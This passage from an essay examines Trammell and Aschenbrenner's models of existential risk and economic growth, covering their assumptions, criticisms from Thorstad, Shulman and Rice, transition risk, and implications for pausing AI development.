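Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the new model is robust to Thorstad's criticism. It answers his main point, because technology now drives the risk directly. But it also assumes that β is greater than α, which means that people can always lower the hazard by holding consumption steady and spending all further gains on safety. Thorstad's asteroid example is a reason to doubt that. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply, in effect, that without this assumption humanity is doomed at any speed, unless consumption falls to nothing. That is a good reason to study the hopeful case, but it isn't evidence for it.

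The new model's result also depends on gamma being above 1. Under log utility (gamma = 1), the hazard keeps falling, but so slowly that the cumulative risk still makes catastrophe certain. If gamma is below 1, faster growth can shorten civilisation's expected lifespan, because a poor, stagnant society might survive longer than a rich one that never becomes much safer.

### A small benefit from ten years' progress

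Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrated the model with a gamma of 1.5, growth of 2% a year and a present hazard of about 0.1% a year. With these values, the hazard peaks about 25 years from now, and humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving in the long run. A sudden ten-year jump in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

That is a small gain for ten years of progress. In the same example, a safety programme that permanently lowered the hazard by 3% of its value would do slightly more good. Todd asked in 2019 whether people who care about the long run should put safety ahead of growth, and Aschenbrenner agreed that this could well be right. These figures also favour safety, although nobody knows what either improvement would cost.

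The hazard also falls slowly. Long after the peak, it drops by about 0.4% a year, so it takes roughly 170 years to halve. The simulated society spends nothing on safety until the peak, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit may be unappealing. They say a small change to the equation would start the spending sooner without altering the long-run result.

The same example shows roughly how much Shulman's criticism matters. Suppose governments count only a twentieth of the benefit of safety, as a country with 5% of the world's people might if it cared only about its own citizens. Safety spending would then start about a century later, and the chance of long-run survival would fall from 65% to below 5%.

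Even then, faster growth would lower the total risk, because people would spend less time at each dangerous level of technology. Steady neglect therefore makes the future far more dangerous but doesn't reverse the paper's conclusion about speed. A race could reverse it if going faster led competitors to cut back on safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that the danger depends on market structure and institutions as well as technical matters, which supports Shulman's emphasis.

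The conclusion can also fail if safety doesn't speed up along with everything else. Rice had raised this in 2019, citing the writer Wei Dai's argument that safe AGI is harder to build than unsafe AGI, so slower growth would leave more time to work on safety. Suppose a dangerous technology arrives in year 50 and a remedy in year 100, with a hazard of 1% a year in between. The total risk is then 39%. If faster growth brings the danger forward to year 25 but the remedy still arrives in year 100, the risk rises to 53%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a more extreme example, in which an unbalanced acceleration reduces the chance of survival to zero.

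### Danger from the change itself

The 2024 paper also addresses a question Rice had asked about Nick Bostrom's comparison of invention to drawing balls from an urn. If one ball destroys civilisation, drawing faster only brings the disaster forward. Trammell conceded in his 2020 reply that real risk depends partly on "experiments that might go wrong", and the 2024 version has a separate section on this "transition risk".

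The effect of speed now depends on ζ. When technology advances twice as fast, the yearly risk from new developments is multiplied by 2^ζ, but the dangerous period lasts half as long. The table shows how doubling the speed changes total risk, which is 63% at normal speed. The last column assumes that people respond ideally by spending more on safety. It uses the paper's example values for β and γ and leaves out any change in how much people value the future.

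| Zeta | Risk at double speed, no response | Risk at double speed, ideal response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (only time exposed matters) | 39% | 39% |
| 0.5 | 51% | 41% |
| 1 (each discovery has a fixed risk) | 63% | 44% |
| 1.5 | 76% | 46% |
| 2 | 86% | 48% |

Without a response, going faster is harmful whenever zeta is above 1. Zeta could be that high if researchers running several dangerous experiments at once had less time to learn from each. With an ideal response, going faster lowers the risk in every row.

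The last column is probably too optimistic. In the equation, one sacrifice of consumption reduces the risk of every experiment under way, so running experiments at the same time means giving up less consumption for the same safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this assumption is reasonable for something like testing wastewater for new diseases, which covers many laboratories at once. It is wrong for protective equipment, which every laboratory has to buy for itself. They present the section only as a limited illustration and say that speed would probably not lower transition risk in some other plausible models.

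### From "faster is safer" to a best speed

The changing claims about speed show how far the paper moved:

| Version | Where the risk comes from | Claim about speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 and 2020 | Consumption, offset by safety output | Faster growth can raise risk at first but improve long-run survival |
| 2024, earlier abstract | Technology, offset by policy | Acceleration "typically decreases" the risk that catastrophe ever happens |
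| 2024, revised | The same, plus the risk of change itself | Acceleration of all technology together lowers risk, except after extreme policy failures or if speed itself adds enough danger |
| December 2025 | Existing technology and new development | The growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may be high |

The revised abstract of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) limits the claim in the earlier 2024 abstract (Aschenbrenner and Trammell, 2024) to "sector-neutral" acceleration, which speeds up everything equally. The full December 2024 paper adds that its argument gives no reason to avoid regulating dangerous technology. One of its mechanisms depends on richer societies regulating more.

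A year later, in *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) shifted their focus from acceleration to the growth rate that minimizes total risk. They contrast this with models like Jones's, in which stopping is perfectly safe. The newsletter 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), which called the paper required reading, quotes a passage explaining that transition risk can limit the best speed. But the best speed stays above zero as long as existing technology poses any danger.

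The safest speed can be above zero and still much slower than today's. Trammell's illustrative split from 2020 put the risk at 0.8% a century from existing dangers and 0.2% from current research. If zeta is 2 for the research risk and policy doesn't respond, the safest speed is twice the present one. If new AI systems then raise the research risk to 10% a century, the safest speed falls to a little over a quarter of the present one, and slowing down that much roughly halves the total risk. Both results are consistent with the December 2025 abstract.

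The later versions support a weaker conclusion than the slogan about stagnation and growth. Every version keeps the idea that richer people would pay more for safety and the warning that a permanent halt leaves existing dangers in place. Whether the world should now grow faster depends on how much of the risk comes from new technology and how well governments respond to that risk, and both are assumptions in the model.

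### What this means for slowing AI

In the January 2025 slides *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) listed three things someone would have to believe before the argument favoured faster AI development. AI would have to speed up technology across the board. Most of the danger would have to come from the state of technology, or else rise not much more than proportionally with the pace of change. And policymakers would have to balance safety against consumption well. They added that the result does not bear on how strictly to regulate the use of AI, or on whether to slow particular kinds of AI development.

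The last belief looks doubtful while companies are racing one another, and many of the people most worried about AI would reject the second. Timing is also a problem. Ten years of ordinary growth at 2% would raise the value of a year of life in Jones's example only from 6 to about 7.5 years of consumption. If AI that can replace human researchers arrives within the next few years, people will be about as willing to pay for safety as they are today. AI could make them much richer very quickly, but only after they had begun to take the risk. One of Aschenbrenner's defenders conceded in 2020 that if AI comes within 50 to 100 years, the long-term benefits of faster growth may never arrive.

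A temporary pause would also add much less risk than permanent stagnation. Delaying all progress by ten years would add about one percentage point of risk at the 2024 paper's hazard of 0.1% a year, and less than a tenth of a point at Trammell's illustrative 0.8% a century. If the delay reduced the risk from AI by more than it added, it would be worthwhile on safety grounds alone.

Newer models of AI development include both sides of this tradeoff. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) assumes that slowing research on AI capabilities gives safety researchers more time before each new ability arrives, but leaves people exposed for longer to the risk at each level of capability. He compares this with moving computing power from an AI company's customers to its safety researchers, which doesn't delay new abilities. In his main example, moving the computing power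 early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 25% to 14%. The best rule he tested that also slows capability research lowers that chance by at most one more percentage point.
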